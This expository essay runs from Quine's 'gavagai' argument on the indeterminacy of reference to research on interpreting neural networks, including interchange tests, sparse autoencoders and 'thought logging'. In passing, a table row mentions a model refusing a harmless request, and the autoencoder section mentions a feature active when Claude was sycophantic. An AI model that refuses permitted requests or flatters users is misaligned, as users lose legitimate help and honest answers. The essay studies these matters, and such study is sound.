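Some philosophers think that no evidence could settle what a word refers to, because there is no fact to find. The most famous argument for this view, in Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), is about a field linguist.

In Quine's example, a linguist is studying an untranslated language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "There's a rabbit", then asks "Gavagai?" in many other situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. If the speaker agrees whenever a rabbit is in view and at no other time, Quine accepts this as good evidence about "Gavagai" as a whole sentence.

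The word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on its rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Anyone who can see a rabbit can also see parts of one and a stage of one, so the speaker will agree in exactly the same situations whichever of the three the word means.

### "Is this the same gavagai?"

Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit part and a rabbit stage. Questions about sameness look more promising. The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then to its tail, and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The answer should be yes if "gavagai" means "rabbit", and no if it means "rabbit part". Asking about one rabbit on Monday and again on Tuesday should likewise distinguish "rabbit" from "rabbit stage".

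But the linguist first has to find out how to say "the same". Suppose the expression *ka* seems to mean this, and the speaker says yes to "this gavagai *ka* that gavagai" in both tests. Quine points out that the linguist can translate *ka* differently to match each translation of "gavagai".

| If "gavagai" means | and *ka* means | then the speaker has said |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | is the same as | this is the same rabbit as that |
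| rabbit stage | is a stage of the same animal as | these are stages of one animal |
| undetached rabbit part | is part of the same animal as | these are parts of one animal |

All three statements are true, so the speaker's answers fit every row. Asking "one gavagai or two?" has the same problem, because the linguist can take the number words to count whole animals even when "gavagai" applies to their parts. Translations of "same", plurals and numbers depend on each other, and Quine thinks the linguist can adjust them together.

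Quine expects real linguists to choose "rabbit", because whole animals stand out and languages tend to have short words for them. He accepts this as a working rule but denies that it is a law of how people speak.

### No fact to find

Ordinary underdetermination ends when the right evidence comes in, as when somebody opens the vault and tests the diamond. Quine makes a stronger claim about "gavagai", known as the indeterminacy of reference. He argues that rival translations could fit everything speakers say or would say in any situation. He also thinks that reference depends on nothing else. If he is right on both points, a linguist who chooses "rabbit stage" hasn't made a mistake, because no fact determines which of the rival translations is correct.

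In the "gavagai" case, the differences between the words cancel out, and each sentence as a whole keeps its translation. Quine also had a more radical thesis, that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still translate some sentences in conflicting ways. One translation could even be true and the other false, as long as nothing a speaker could observe would prompt agreement with either.

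Quine gave no example of two such manuals, because writing a second one would mean retranslating the whole language from scratch. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, finds no good argument for or against this thesis and guesses that any such indeterminacy is slight. The arguments about reference don't depend on the thesis. Nimtz (2005) points out in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* that reference could be indeterminate even if every sentence had a definite meaning.

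### Changing every word at once

In 1981, Putnam gave a version of the argument that reassigns all the names and predicates together, without changing "same" or the number words. For example, in a small language with three names and two predicates, every reference could move one step, from London to Sydney, Sydney to Oslo, and Oslo to London.

| Expression | Ordinarily refers or applies to | On the new scheme |
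|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Sydney |
| "Sydney" | Sydney | Oslo |
| "Oslo" | Oslo | London |
| "is in Europe" | London, Oslo | Sydney, London |
| "has over two million people" | London, Sydney | Sydney, Oslo |

"London is in Europe" is true on the ordinary scheme. On the new scheme, "London" refers to Sydney and "is in Europe" applies to Sydney, so the sentence is still true. "Oslo has over two million people" is false on the ordinary scheme. On the new scheme, "Oslo" refers to London and "has over two million people" doesn't apply to London, so the sentence is still false. The other four simple sentences also keep their truth values. So does "Exactly one city is in Europe and has over two million people", though Sydney is now the city that makes it true.

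This works for any language of this kind, however large. Let *f* be a function that moves each object to a different one, with no two objects landing in the same place. A name that referred to *a* now refers to *f*(*a*), and a predicate that applied to the set *F* now applies to *f*[*F*], the set of things that the members of *F* move to. Then

*f*(*a*) is in *f*[*F*] exactly when *a* is in *F*,

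so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and", "every" or "the same as" do too.

A linguist cannot detect the new scheme by changing the facts, because Putnam's version, as Nimtz explains, applies *f* afresh in each possible situation. Suppose London shrinks to one million people. "London has over two million people" should become false, but it would stay true if the predicate still applied to Sydney and Oslo. In Putnam's version, the predicate now applies only to Oslo, because only Sydney has, in the ordinary sense, over two million people. "London" still refers to Sydney, so the sentence is false. The two schemes therefore agree on truth conditions as well as truth values, and no contrastive context can separate them.

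People's actions don't show which scheme is correct either. Under the new scheme, "London" refers to Sydney, but "fly to" is also reinterpreted, so that you "fly to" Sydney by taking a plane to London. If somebody asks you to fly to London and you do, your action therefore fits both schemes.

To get from this result to indeterminacy, the argument needs two premises:

1. The way people use a language, which includes what they would say in every possible situation, is all that fixes what its words refer to.
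2. Many very different reference schemes fit that use equally well.

It follows that no fact makes one of those schemes correct. The mathematics proves that many schemes agree on truth conditions, but this supports the second premise only if use consists only of which sentences people accept in which situations.

Nimtz argues that the use of a word includes its connection to what speakers are reacting to when they say it. When a hiker sees a tiger and shouts "A tiger!", the hiker is reacting to the tiger. A scheme on which "tiger" refers to a number, or to everything in the universe except the tiger, leaves out this connection. Nimtz therefore allows only schemes on which such words refer to something in the same place as the tiger. He also requires that it be able to cause things, which excludes the tiger's centre of gravity. He finds few candidates left besides the tiger and its surface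 or texture, and concludes that reference is at worst slightly indeterminate.

A follower of Quine could answer that what the hiker sees prompts the whole sentence, and would do so whichever scheme of reference we chose. Nimtz must also assume that a word in such a sentence refers to something at the spot the speaker is reacting to. This assumption is plausible and would rule out Sydney as the reference of "London", but it would not rule out rabbit parts or stages as the reference of "rabbit", because they are exactly where the rabbits are.

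### White rabbits and rabbit ears

Gareth Evans replied to Quine in 1975 by asking how "gavagai" combines with other words. Suppose speakers see a brown rabbit with one white foot and deny that it is a "white gavagai". Evans tried three accounts of what "white" applies to if "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts.

- **White things.** The foot is white and is a rabbit part, so speakers should have said yes.
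- **Parts of white rabbits.** This gives the right answer for the brown rabbit, but "white house" no longer makes sense, because no house is part of a white rabbit.
- **Parts of any white thing.** This handles houses, but a toe on the white foot is part of a white thing and also part of a rabbit, so speakers should again have said yes.

Evans didn't claim to have ruled out every possible scheme. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, responds by writing out full rules for a part of English, using the smallest possible rabbit parts. In his scheme, "white" applies to a speck of rabbit if the whole it belongs to has a white surface, and the context determines which whole counts. A speck in a brown rabbit's white foot is therefore "white" when people are talking about feet, but not when they are talking about rabbits. The scheme gives the right answers to all of Evans's cases.

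Jerry Fodor's 1993 objection is harder to answer. English speakers reject the sentence "Something is both a rabbit and an ear". But if "rabbit" applied to rabbit parts and "ear" to ear parts, the sentence would be true, because any speck of a rabbit's ear is both a rabbit part and an ear part.

Williams tries the same solution. He lets "rabbit" apply to the speck only when people are talking about whole rabbits, and "ear" only when they are talking about ears. But people can change what they are talking about in the middle of a sentence, and Williams relies on this to get other sentences right. If the context changes between "rabbit" and "ear", Fodor's sentence comes out true. Somebody who tugs the white ear of a mostly black rabbit could then say that it is a white ear and also a mostly black rabbit, and this would be literally true, though most of us would take it as a pun.

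Fodor's sentence therefore works as a contrastive context, and a consultant who rejects it gives evidence against the rabbit-part meaning. A follower of Quine could still look for a new translation of "something is both". Quine thought that a linguist could identify "and" between sentences from speakers' answers alone, but that "some" and "all" depend on what the words apply to. But somebody would have to write out the new translation and check that it works, and Williams's attempt shows how hard that is.

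### Rabbit stages

Fodor's sentence does not count against the rabbit-stage meaning, because a stage of an ear is only part of a stage of a rabbit, so nothing is both an ear stage and a rabbit stage. Williams tests the rabbit-stage meaning on sentences that should be harder to reconcile with it.

Tense is the obvious difficulty for a rabbit-stage scheme, and Evans argued that such a scheme would get it wrong. "A rabbit was running and is now sitting still" seems to describe something that lasts, but a stage exists only for an instant. Williams thinks he can answer Evans with a solution borrowed from philosophers who think ordinary objects really are stages. Each stage has counterparts, which are the other stages of the same animal. The sentence is true if a stage that is now sitting still has an earlier counterpart that was running.

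The rabbit-stage scheme can also handle counting if people count stages of the same animal only once, which is the same adjustment that Quine made to "same". Without that adjustment, the scheme gives the wrong number. If one rabbit sits in a hutch all Tuesday, infinitely many rabbit stages have been in the hutch, but speakers will say that there was one rabbit.

The scheme has to change to handle "John read *War and Peace* yesterday". This sentence is false if John read only the last page yesterday, so its truth depends on a stretch of time rather than a single instant. Williams therefore lets verbs like "read" apply to a stage relative to a stretch of time, and the meaning of "rabbit" can stay the same.

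The rabbit-stage scheme has some odd results. Suppose a sculptor shaped a lump of clay into a statue 35 years ago, and the clay is millions of years old. The statue and the clay share the same present stage, so "Something is both exactly 35 years old and millions of years old" can be true if the context changes halfway through the sentence. Williams accepts this, and thinks the sentence sounds all right if one adds "as a statue" and "as a lump of clay".

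A linguist could ask a consultant to judge the sentence, but a rejection would be weak evidence. The scheme makes the sentence true only in unusual contexts, so it too predicts that speakers will normally reject the sentence. Many people also have no settled view about whether a statue and its clay are one thing or two.

Williams concludes that the rabbit and rabbit-stage schemes predict the same answers in all but far-fetched contexts. He has shown this only for a fairly rich part of English, so the result is less secure than Putnam's. It also assumes that rabbit stages exist, and Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, acknowledges that somebody who denies this can dismiss the rival scheme. But somebody who thinks that rabbits are more than a series of stages, and that the stages exist too, still has to explain why "rabbit" refers to rabbits rather than to their stages.

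### Lewis and natural properties

David Lewis rejected the premise that use alone fixes reference. He held that some properties are more natural than others, in that they mark real similarities between things. On the new scheme for the three cities, "is in Europe" applies to Sydney and London, which have nothing relevant in common except their places in the circle. He thought the correct scheme is the one that best combines fitting people's use with assigning natural properties. This standard would also favour "green" over "grue", whatever words people had used before.

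Putnam objected to such proposals that "Reference favours natural properties" is one more English sentence, which a suitable new scheme can also make true by changing what "reference" and "natural" apply to. Lewis replied that he was stating a condition a scheme has to meet, not adding a sentence for it to make true. If a recipe needs salt, you can't satisfy it by calling sugar "salt". Lewis's reply works only if naturalness is a feature of the world and not of our descriptions, which Putnam doubted.

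Naturalness counts clearly against the new scheme for the three cities. It helps less with rabbits and rabbit stages, because it isn't obvious which is the more natural kind.

Lewis's rule might also give the wrong meanings. Suppose we measure how natural a meaning is by how short its definition is in terms of basic physics. A definition of "rabbit" in those terms would be very long. Williams's thesis describes a scheme on which all our words are about numbers, and if the physical world is complicated enough, the definitions in that scheme could be shorter. Lewis's rule would then make reference definite, but "rabbit" would refer to numbers. Adding Nimtz's requirement about place would prevent this, since numbers have no location.

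### Davidson's acceptance

Donald Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate but thought this was harmless. He compared reference schemes to temperature scales. A day can be 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and no fact makes one number the real temperature. Either scale works as long as you don't mix the two. Mixing reference schemes also causes errors. If "London" refers to Sydney but "is in Europe" keeps its ordinary meaning, "London is in Europe" becomes false. For Davidson, the evidence about a language concerns whole sentences, and reference is a tool for working out when those sentences are true, so any scheme that gets their truth conditions right is acceptable.

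Nimtz finds it hard to accept that reference is indeterminate. If it is, "Gene Kelly was the greatest dancer ever" is as much about Mount Everest as about Gene Kelly, and we can't use names to pick out one thing and not another. Davidson's partial answer is that the sentence is true, on every scheme of reference, in exactly the situations where Kelly was the greatest dancer. But he gives up the idea that the name by itself is connected to Kelly.

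In *The price of inscrutability*, Williams (2008) examines the consequences of accepting that reference is indeterminate, starting from the idea that reasoning depends on words keeping their meanings from moment to moment. Suppose a scheme of reference is ordinary until noon and then shifts every reference around the circle of cities. Just before noon, somebody says "London is in Europe". Just after, when "London" refers to a different city, they say "London has over two million people" and conclude that some city in Europe has over two million people.

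All three sentences are true on this scheme, as they should be, but "London" refers to London in one premise and to Sydney in the other. We normally explain why the reasoning is good by saying that the name refers to the same city both times. If the scheme that changes at noon is as correct as the ordinary one, there is no fact about whether the name does refer to the same city. The reasoning would still never lead from truths to a falsehood, so we would lose our explanation of the logic without having to change anything we say or do. Whether that loss is harmless depends on how much the explanation matters to us.

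### What elicitation can separate

Fieldworkers mostly carry on without settling whether reference is indeterminate. Krifka set aside the possibility that a word for rabbits means rabbit parts, because people share broad ways of dividing up the world. *A practical epistemology for semantic elicitation* (Bohnemeyer, 2011) explains why the dispute matters so little to fieldwork. Linguists can't read minds, so they work out what a word means from the situations in which people apply it, much as children do. Unlike children, they can also ask about situations where it doesn't apply. Only sentences have truth conditions, so linguists learn about a word from what it contributes to the truth conditions of sentences.

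Bohnemeyer's example is a Yucatec Maya verb that combines "extinguish" and "blow". Speakers see no contradiction in saying that somebody extinguish-blew the candle and it didn't go out, so the verb means something like "blow at, as if to put out" rather than the "blow out" that its parts suggest. The two candidate meanings give the sentence different truth conditions, so one judgment can decide between them. Putnam's schemes give every sentence the same truth conditions as the ordinary scheme does. A dictionary based on one of his schemes would therefore predict the same judgments as an ordinary dictionary, and it would be much harder to use.

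Bohnemeyer recognises that truth conditions can't capture every difference in meaning. "The glass is half full" and "The glass is half empty" are true in the same situations but don't mean the same. A linguist can look for a difference in felicity, for example by asking which sentence suits somebody who is filling the glass. This test can't distinguish between Putnam's schemes, because they interpret the same sentences, so every fact about when people find those sentences appropriate fits both.

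His "Golden Rule" is that an answer becomes data only when the linguist has established how the speaker understood the question and what they meant by the reply. For "gavagai", checking this means asking more questions, and a follower of Quine will offer a second translation of those questions too. Asking in English doesn't avoid the problem, because the argument also applies to the English word "rabbit".

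The table shows which candidate meanings elicitation can tell apart. "Adjusted" means that the rival scheme also changes the meanings of other words to compensate.

| Candidate meanings | Can elicitation separate them? |
|---|---|
| "can", or either "can" or "should" (*o'qa*) | Yes, with negation |
| "could hurt somebody", or "of a kind the model was trained to refuse" | Yes, with a harmless request that the model refuses |
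| "green", or one version of "grue" | Yes, by describing a buried stone |
| rabbit, or rabbit part or stage, with no other words adjusted | Yes, with "the same gavagai" |
| rabbit, or rabbit part, adjusted | Probably, with "both a rabbit and an ear" |
| rabbit, or rabbit stage, adjusted | Only in far-fetched contexts, if at all |
| tiger, or tiger's surface, adjusted | No |
| London, or Sydney, adjusted | No |

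When elicitation can't separate two interpretations, each is an interpretation of the whole language. A linguist who takes "gavagai" to mean "rabbit stage" must also reinterpret other words to fit what speakers say. So if the linguist holds the other words fixed, a suitable context could reveal any difference in what one word contributes to truth conditions. A definite answer for the last two rows requires something besides speakers' judgments. Nimtz's requirements about place and causes exclude Sydney but not the tiger's surface, which would have to be excluded as a less natural referent.

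## How far internal evidence narrows the possible readings

Quine's linguist and Davidson's interpreter had only speakers' behaviour to go on. As Chalmers points out, David Lewis set a different task in 1974, in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody can know that much about a person, but an investigator with full access to a language model's network comes close to knowing it about the model.

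Internal evidence clearly rules out some readings that fit the model's behaviour, but most results so far suggest that it doesn't leave only one.

Choosing between readings doesn't always require internal evidence. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares Quine's linguist to an image classifier that learned to label snowy scenes "wolf" because the wolves in its training photos all stood in snow. Testing the classifier on a photo of a wolf on grass would help show whether its label means "wolf" or "snow". Looking inside a network is most useful when two readings predict the same output for every input.

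### Two ways to compute the same answer

Exclusive or (XOR) is a function that outputs true when exactly one of its two inputs is on. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. It could also check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. The two methods give the same output for all four combinations of inputs, so behaviour can't show which one a network uses, but their intermediate steps differ.

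Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron seems to compute "at least one is on" if we count anything above 0.5 as a yes, and "both are on" if we count only values above 1.5. An interchange test can narrow down these readings. The investigator runs the network with one input on, but copies in the neuron's activation from a run with both on. "At least one is on" is true in both runs, so if that reading is right, copying the activation should change nothing. If the network's answer flips from yes to no, the reading is wrong.

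Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical operations that fitted their activations. The average circuit allowed about 536 labellings, which makes more than 45,000 in total.

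They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched each step under interchange. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

Larger networks had more readings. When the researchers increased the number of neurons per layer from two to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

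The largest of these numbers overstate the problem because many of the readings place the same algorithm in different neurons. The labels also only had to fit the recorded activations, so interchange tests might exclude some readings. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed those tests. Training a network to compute several functions instead of one reduced the number of readings, which is encouraging because language models do many things at once. The effect levelled off after four functions.

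### Matching any algorithm to a network

Language models spread information across many neurons, so investigators rarely try to match a step in an algorithm to particular neurons. They first convert the activations into new coordinates using a reversible function called an alignment map. They then swap one or more coordinates between two runs, convert back, and let the network continue. The score is how often the network's answer matches the one the algorithm would give after the corresponding swap.

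Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible function can serve as the map, every algorithm for a task gets a perfect score on every network that does the task, under the following conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Each layer has different activations for different inputs.
- Each layer has some activations that would produce each possible answer.
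- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

These conditions are fairly mild for a language model. But the theorem applies only if the network already gives the same answers as the algorithm, so it doesn't show that a network that adds can be interpreted as one that multiplies.

A map can get a perfect score even when most of the algorithm is in the map rather than the network. Since every input has its own activations, the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's value at a given step, and write that value into a coordinate. After the exchange, the map runs backwards and can produce activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

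The researchers also trained maps on real language models. In a sentence about Juana and Kristi that ends with "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm for this task has one intermediate step, which records the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, the algorithm scored 100% on untrained models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the maps must have supplied the ability.

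Linear maps, which in these experiments could only rotate or reflect the coordinates, came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training. The flexible maps did badly when the test sentences used names that weren't in their training sentences. An investigator can therefore check a map by running the same search on an untrained copy of the model, and by testing the map on names left out of its training sentences.

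### Putnam's schemes and Lewis's natural properties

The theorem resembles Putnam's argument about London and Sydney, in which a change in what the names refer to goes unnoticed because what the predicates apply to changes to match. Similarly, an unrestricted alignment map rearranges the activations, but running the map backwards undoes the rearrangement before the network continues.

But Putnam's argument is about how words relate to things in the world, while an alignment map relates a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm. Suppose interchange tests ruled out all but one algorithm for how a model counts rabbits, and one step of that algorithm checks whether Monday's rabbit is the same as Tuesday's. A follower of Quine could describe this step as checking whether two rabbit stages belong to the same animal. So finding the correct algorithm would not settle what "rabbit" refers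 to.

A different argument, which Putnam made in 1988, is closer to the theorem. He argued that if we can match physical states to computational ones however we like, physical systems count as running programs far too easily. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect this argument to the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, all the algorithms the theorem allows. But they think most of these are poor explanations, because a good explanation should help predict what the network will do with new inputs.

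In their example, a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ, as opposed to one matching and the other not. If the child judges each pair and then compares the judgments, we can predict that the child will also succeed with a pair of arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. A codebook for the shapes and faces would fit the original answers equally well, but we couldn't use it to predict the child's answers about arrows.

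Allowing only linear maps, like Lewis's preference for natural properties, adds a requirement beyond fitting the evidence. Both raise Goodman's question about "grue", which is whether the preferred reading is simple only in the terms we started with. For networks, we have at least a partial answer, because each layer begins by multiplying the activations by fixed numbers and adding up the results, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues consider linearity a decent rule of thumb for what information a system can use from its own states.

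The comparison with Lewis is also limited because natural properties belong to things in the world, whereas a linear map only describes how one network stores information. A network that stores "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" along equally simple directions would give us no reason to think that either is the more natural kind. The linear assumption can also be false. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, although they knew of no such case in a large language model.

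### Linear maps can mislead too

Linear maps can support false readings even when they are the right kind of map. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to an English model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no effect on the output. An interchange test can then seem to show that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", even though English verbs don't agree with gender.

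In the invented figures below, the gender neuron is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". A separate direction controls the verb. Values below 0 produce "is" and values above 0 produce "are". Both subjects are singular, so both have a verb value of −0.5. The map replaces the gender and verb values with their sum and their difference (gender minus verb).

| Run | Gender | Verb | Sum | Difference | Output |
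|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | "is" |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | "is" |
| "The man", with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | "are" |

Copying the woman's sum into the man's run changes the verb to "are" because the map mixed a number that has no effect with one that controls the verb. The model doesn't use gender to choose the verb, though the swap makes it look as if it does. The researchers call such a mixture a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can produce one whenever one direction cleanly separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the gaps between groups are large enough compared with the spread within them. They then found one linking gender to verbs in Pythia 1B, a real model.

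That reading is implausible, but they also found a parasite feature for a more plausible one. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1, and other researchers had suggested that a model might also record internally whether to carry. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation seemed to isolate this record. Copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into the computation of 27 + 64 could change the answer from 91 to 81.

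The "carry" reading had passed the interchange test, but further internal evidence cast doubt on it. Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered Llama's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. So Llama's addition barely depends on those dimensions, unless other parts of the network made up for the loss. The direction that separated the inputs was also at a right angle to the one that steered the answer, whereas for ordinary subject-verb agreement in number, the same direction could do both.

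### Letting a tool choose the features

All these methods test a reading that the investigator already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without one. It is a small network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. If *h* is the original list of activations, *z* the long list and *ĥ* the rebuilt version, then

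*z* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) and *ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂.

Here σ sets most of the numbers in *z* to zero. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to bring *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. Each number in *z* is the strength of one feature, and each feature has a direction in the activation space. The autoencoder therefore describes any activation as a sum of a few directions.

Chalmers describes an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Another feature was active when Claude was being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that a model could be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so researchers still need to label features carefully.

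Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, both in how it reads the activations and in how it rebuilds them. Only 30% of features were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on a much smaller Pythia model. These results count against the hope, held by many researchers, that autoencoders would reveal the units a model really uses, because training one twice should then give the same features.

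Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of features appeared in only one of them. Many of these unshared features had clear explanations, so they weren't all noise. An older type of autoencoder learned more consistent features from run to run, which suggests that the differences come partly from the type of autoencoder used.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that features in a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. They recommend choosing a size that suits the task or looking for basic units with another method. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that if separate runs disagree, they can't be reliably recovering the model's true features. Agreement wouldn't prove that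 the recovered features are the true ones, because every run might make the same mistake.

Some features are more stable than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of a close match in another run. That is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the autoencoders were smaller and the test for a match was looser. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to features of text such as punctuation and word fragments.

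The unstable features also covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, even though the individual directions differed. Similarly, we can describe any position on a floor by how far north and east it is, or by how far north-east and north-west. If a model uses the whole region and gives no pair of directions a special role, there may be no fact about which pair is right. This would be real indeterminacy about how to divide up activations, not about what words refer to. It would also be fairly harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit in Davidson's analogy.

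### When different systems must agree

Some results suggest that different systems will arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two observers who make the same predictions must have concepts that translate into each other. Suppose Alice and Bob both study 2,000 flips of a bent coin. Alice explains the flips by the coin's bias, and Bob explains them by some other hidden variable. Alice's variable can be calculated from Bob's if two conditions hold:

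- Alice could work out her variable from the first 1,000 flips alone, and also from the last 1,000 alone.
- Once Bob knows the value of his variable, the first 1,000 flips tell him nothing more about the last 1,000.

To see why, we can fix the value of Bob's variable. If Alice's variable could still have more than one value, we could use the first half of the flips to find out which one it had. We would then know more about the second half, since the second half also determines Alice's variable. But by the second condition, once we know Bob's variable, the first half gives us no more information about the second. So for each value of Bob's variable, Alice's can have only one value.

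Flipping a real coin 1,000 times gives its bias to within about 3 percentage points, so the first condition holds only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions of the result.

Some everyday concepts may come close to meeting the conditions. For example, we can often tell that a rabbit is present from its ears alone or its tail alone. But "a rabbit is here" and "a rabbit stage is here" are true at exactly the same times, so each can be calculated from the other. The theorem can therefore guarantee that Alice's concept translates into Bob's without showing whether each one's concept is "rabbit" or "rabbit stage".

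Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of agreement between real models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They studied models that turn a passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They trained a translator from one model's lists to another's without giving it the same passage in both forms. The translator had to produce lists that looked like the second model's, preserve the distances between passages, and recover the original list when it translated back. Its translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's own lists for the same passages.

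This is like fitting one unlabelled map of an island over another. There is only one way to line them up if both maps show the same island and its coast is irregular, but a perfectly round island would fit at any angle. The translator's success is therefore good evidence that the models arrange passages in similar ways, and that the arrangement is irregular enough to allow only one good fit.

However, the models had all learned from human writing, and the translator had large samples of similar text from each. Its success also doesn't show what the passages refer to. If one model had learned from the English of Twin Earth, the translator would probably work just as well, matching passages about H₂O with passages about XYZ.

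### Reading beliefs from the inside

Chalmers wants to go beyond finding concepts and build a "thought logging" system, which would record a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as it runs. In a game of chess, the log might show that the model has the goal of winning and is 80% confident that moving its queen to f8 will achieve it. A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

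Chalmers describes a step in this direction by Feng and colleagues, who used several probes on a model reading about a small imaginary world. One probe identified people's names, another identified countries, and a third matched names to countries. By combining the probes, the researchers could read from the activations that Greg lives in Italy. But Chalmers notes that probes don't obviously extend to attitudes such as goals, which a full log would need to include.

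Friedman and Duede think internal methods are too fragile for this work by themselves, and one of Chalmers's own examples supports their view. Researchers edited the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't respond to the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". An investigator who looked only at the travel advice might have recorded a belief that the model had only in some contexts.

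Behavioural tests exposed that problem, but no behavioural test could tell apart the two ways of computing XOR. Friedman and Duede don't propose giving up internal tools, and Chalmers counts a state's effects on behaviour as evidence of what that state represents. They disagree mostly about whether behavioural or internal evidence should come first.

Geiger and colleagues' position suggests a way to use both internal and behavioural evidence, by judging an internal reading on whether it predicts behaviour that nobody has observed yet. They cite an experiment in which locating a model's intermediate steps with linear maps helped to predict how well it would do on altered versions of a task. For instance, the original task might be to say whether a price in Canadian dollars falls between two numbers, and the altered version might use Turkish lira.

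More than one reading may pass this test. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this needn't matter if the readings are useful for prediction and control. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Two readings of a model's "harmful" that predicted the same behaviour in every situation would be equally good for deciding whether to deploy the model. If their predictions differed in some situation, an investigator could test the model there.

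On Putnam's view, even a complete log couldn't show whether a model's "water" refers to H₂O or to XYZ, the liquid that resembles water on his imagined Twin Earth. Chalmers suggests including facts about the model's environment where they are available. When those facts are missing, the log could replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which would work for most purposes on either planet.
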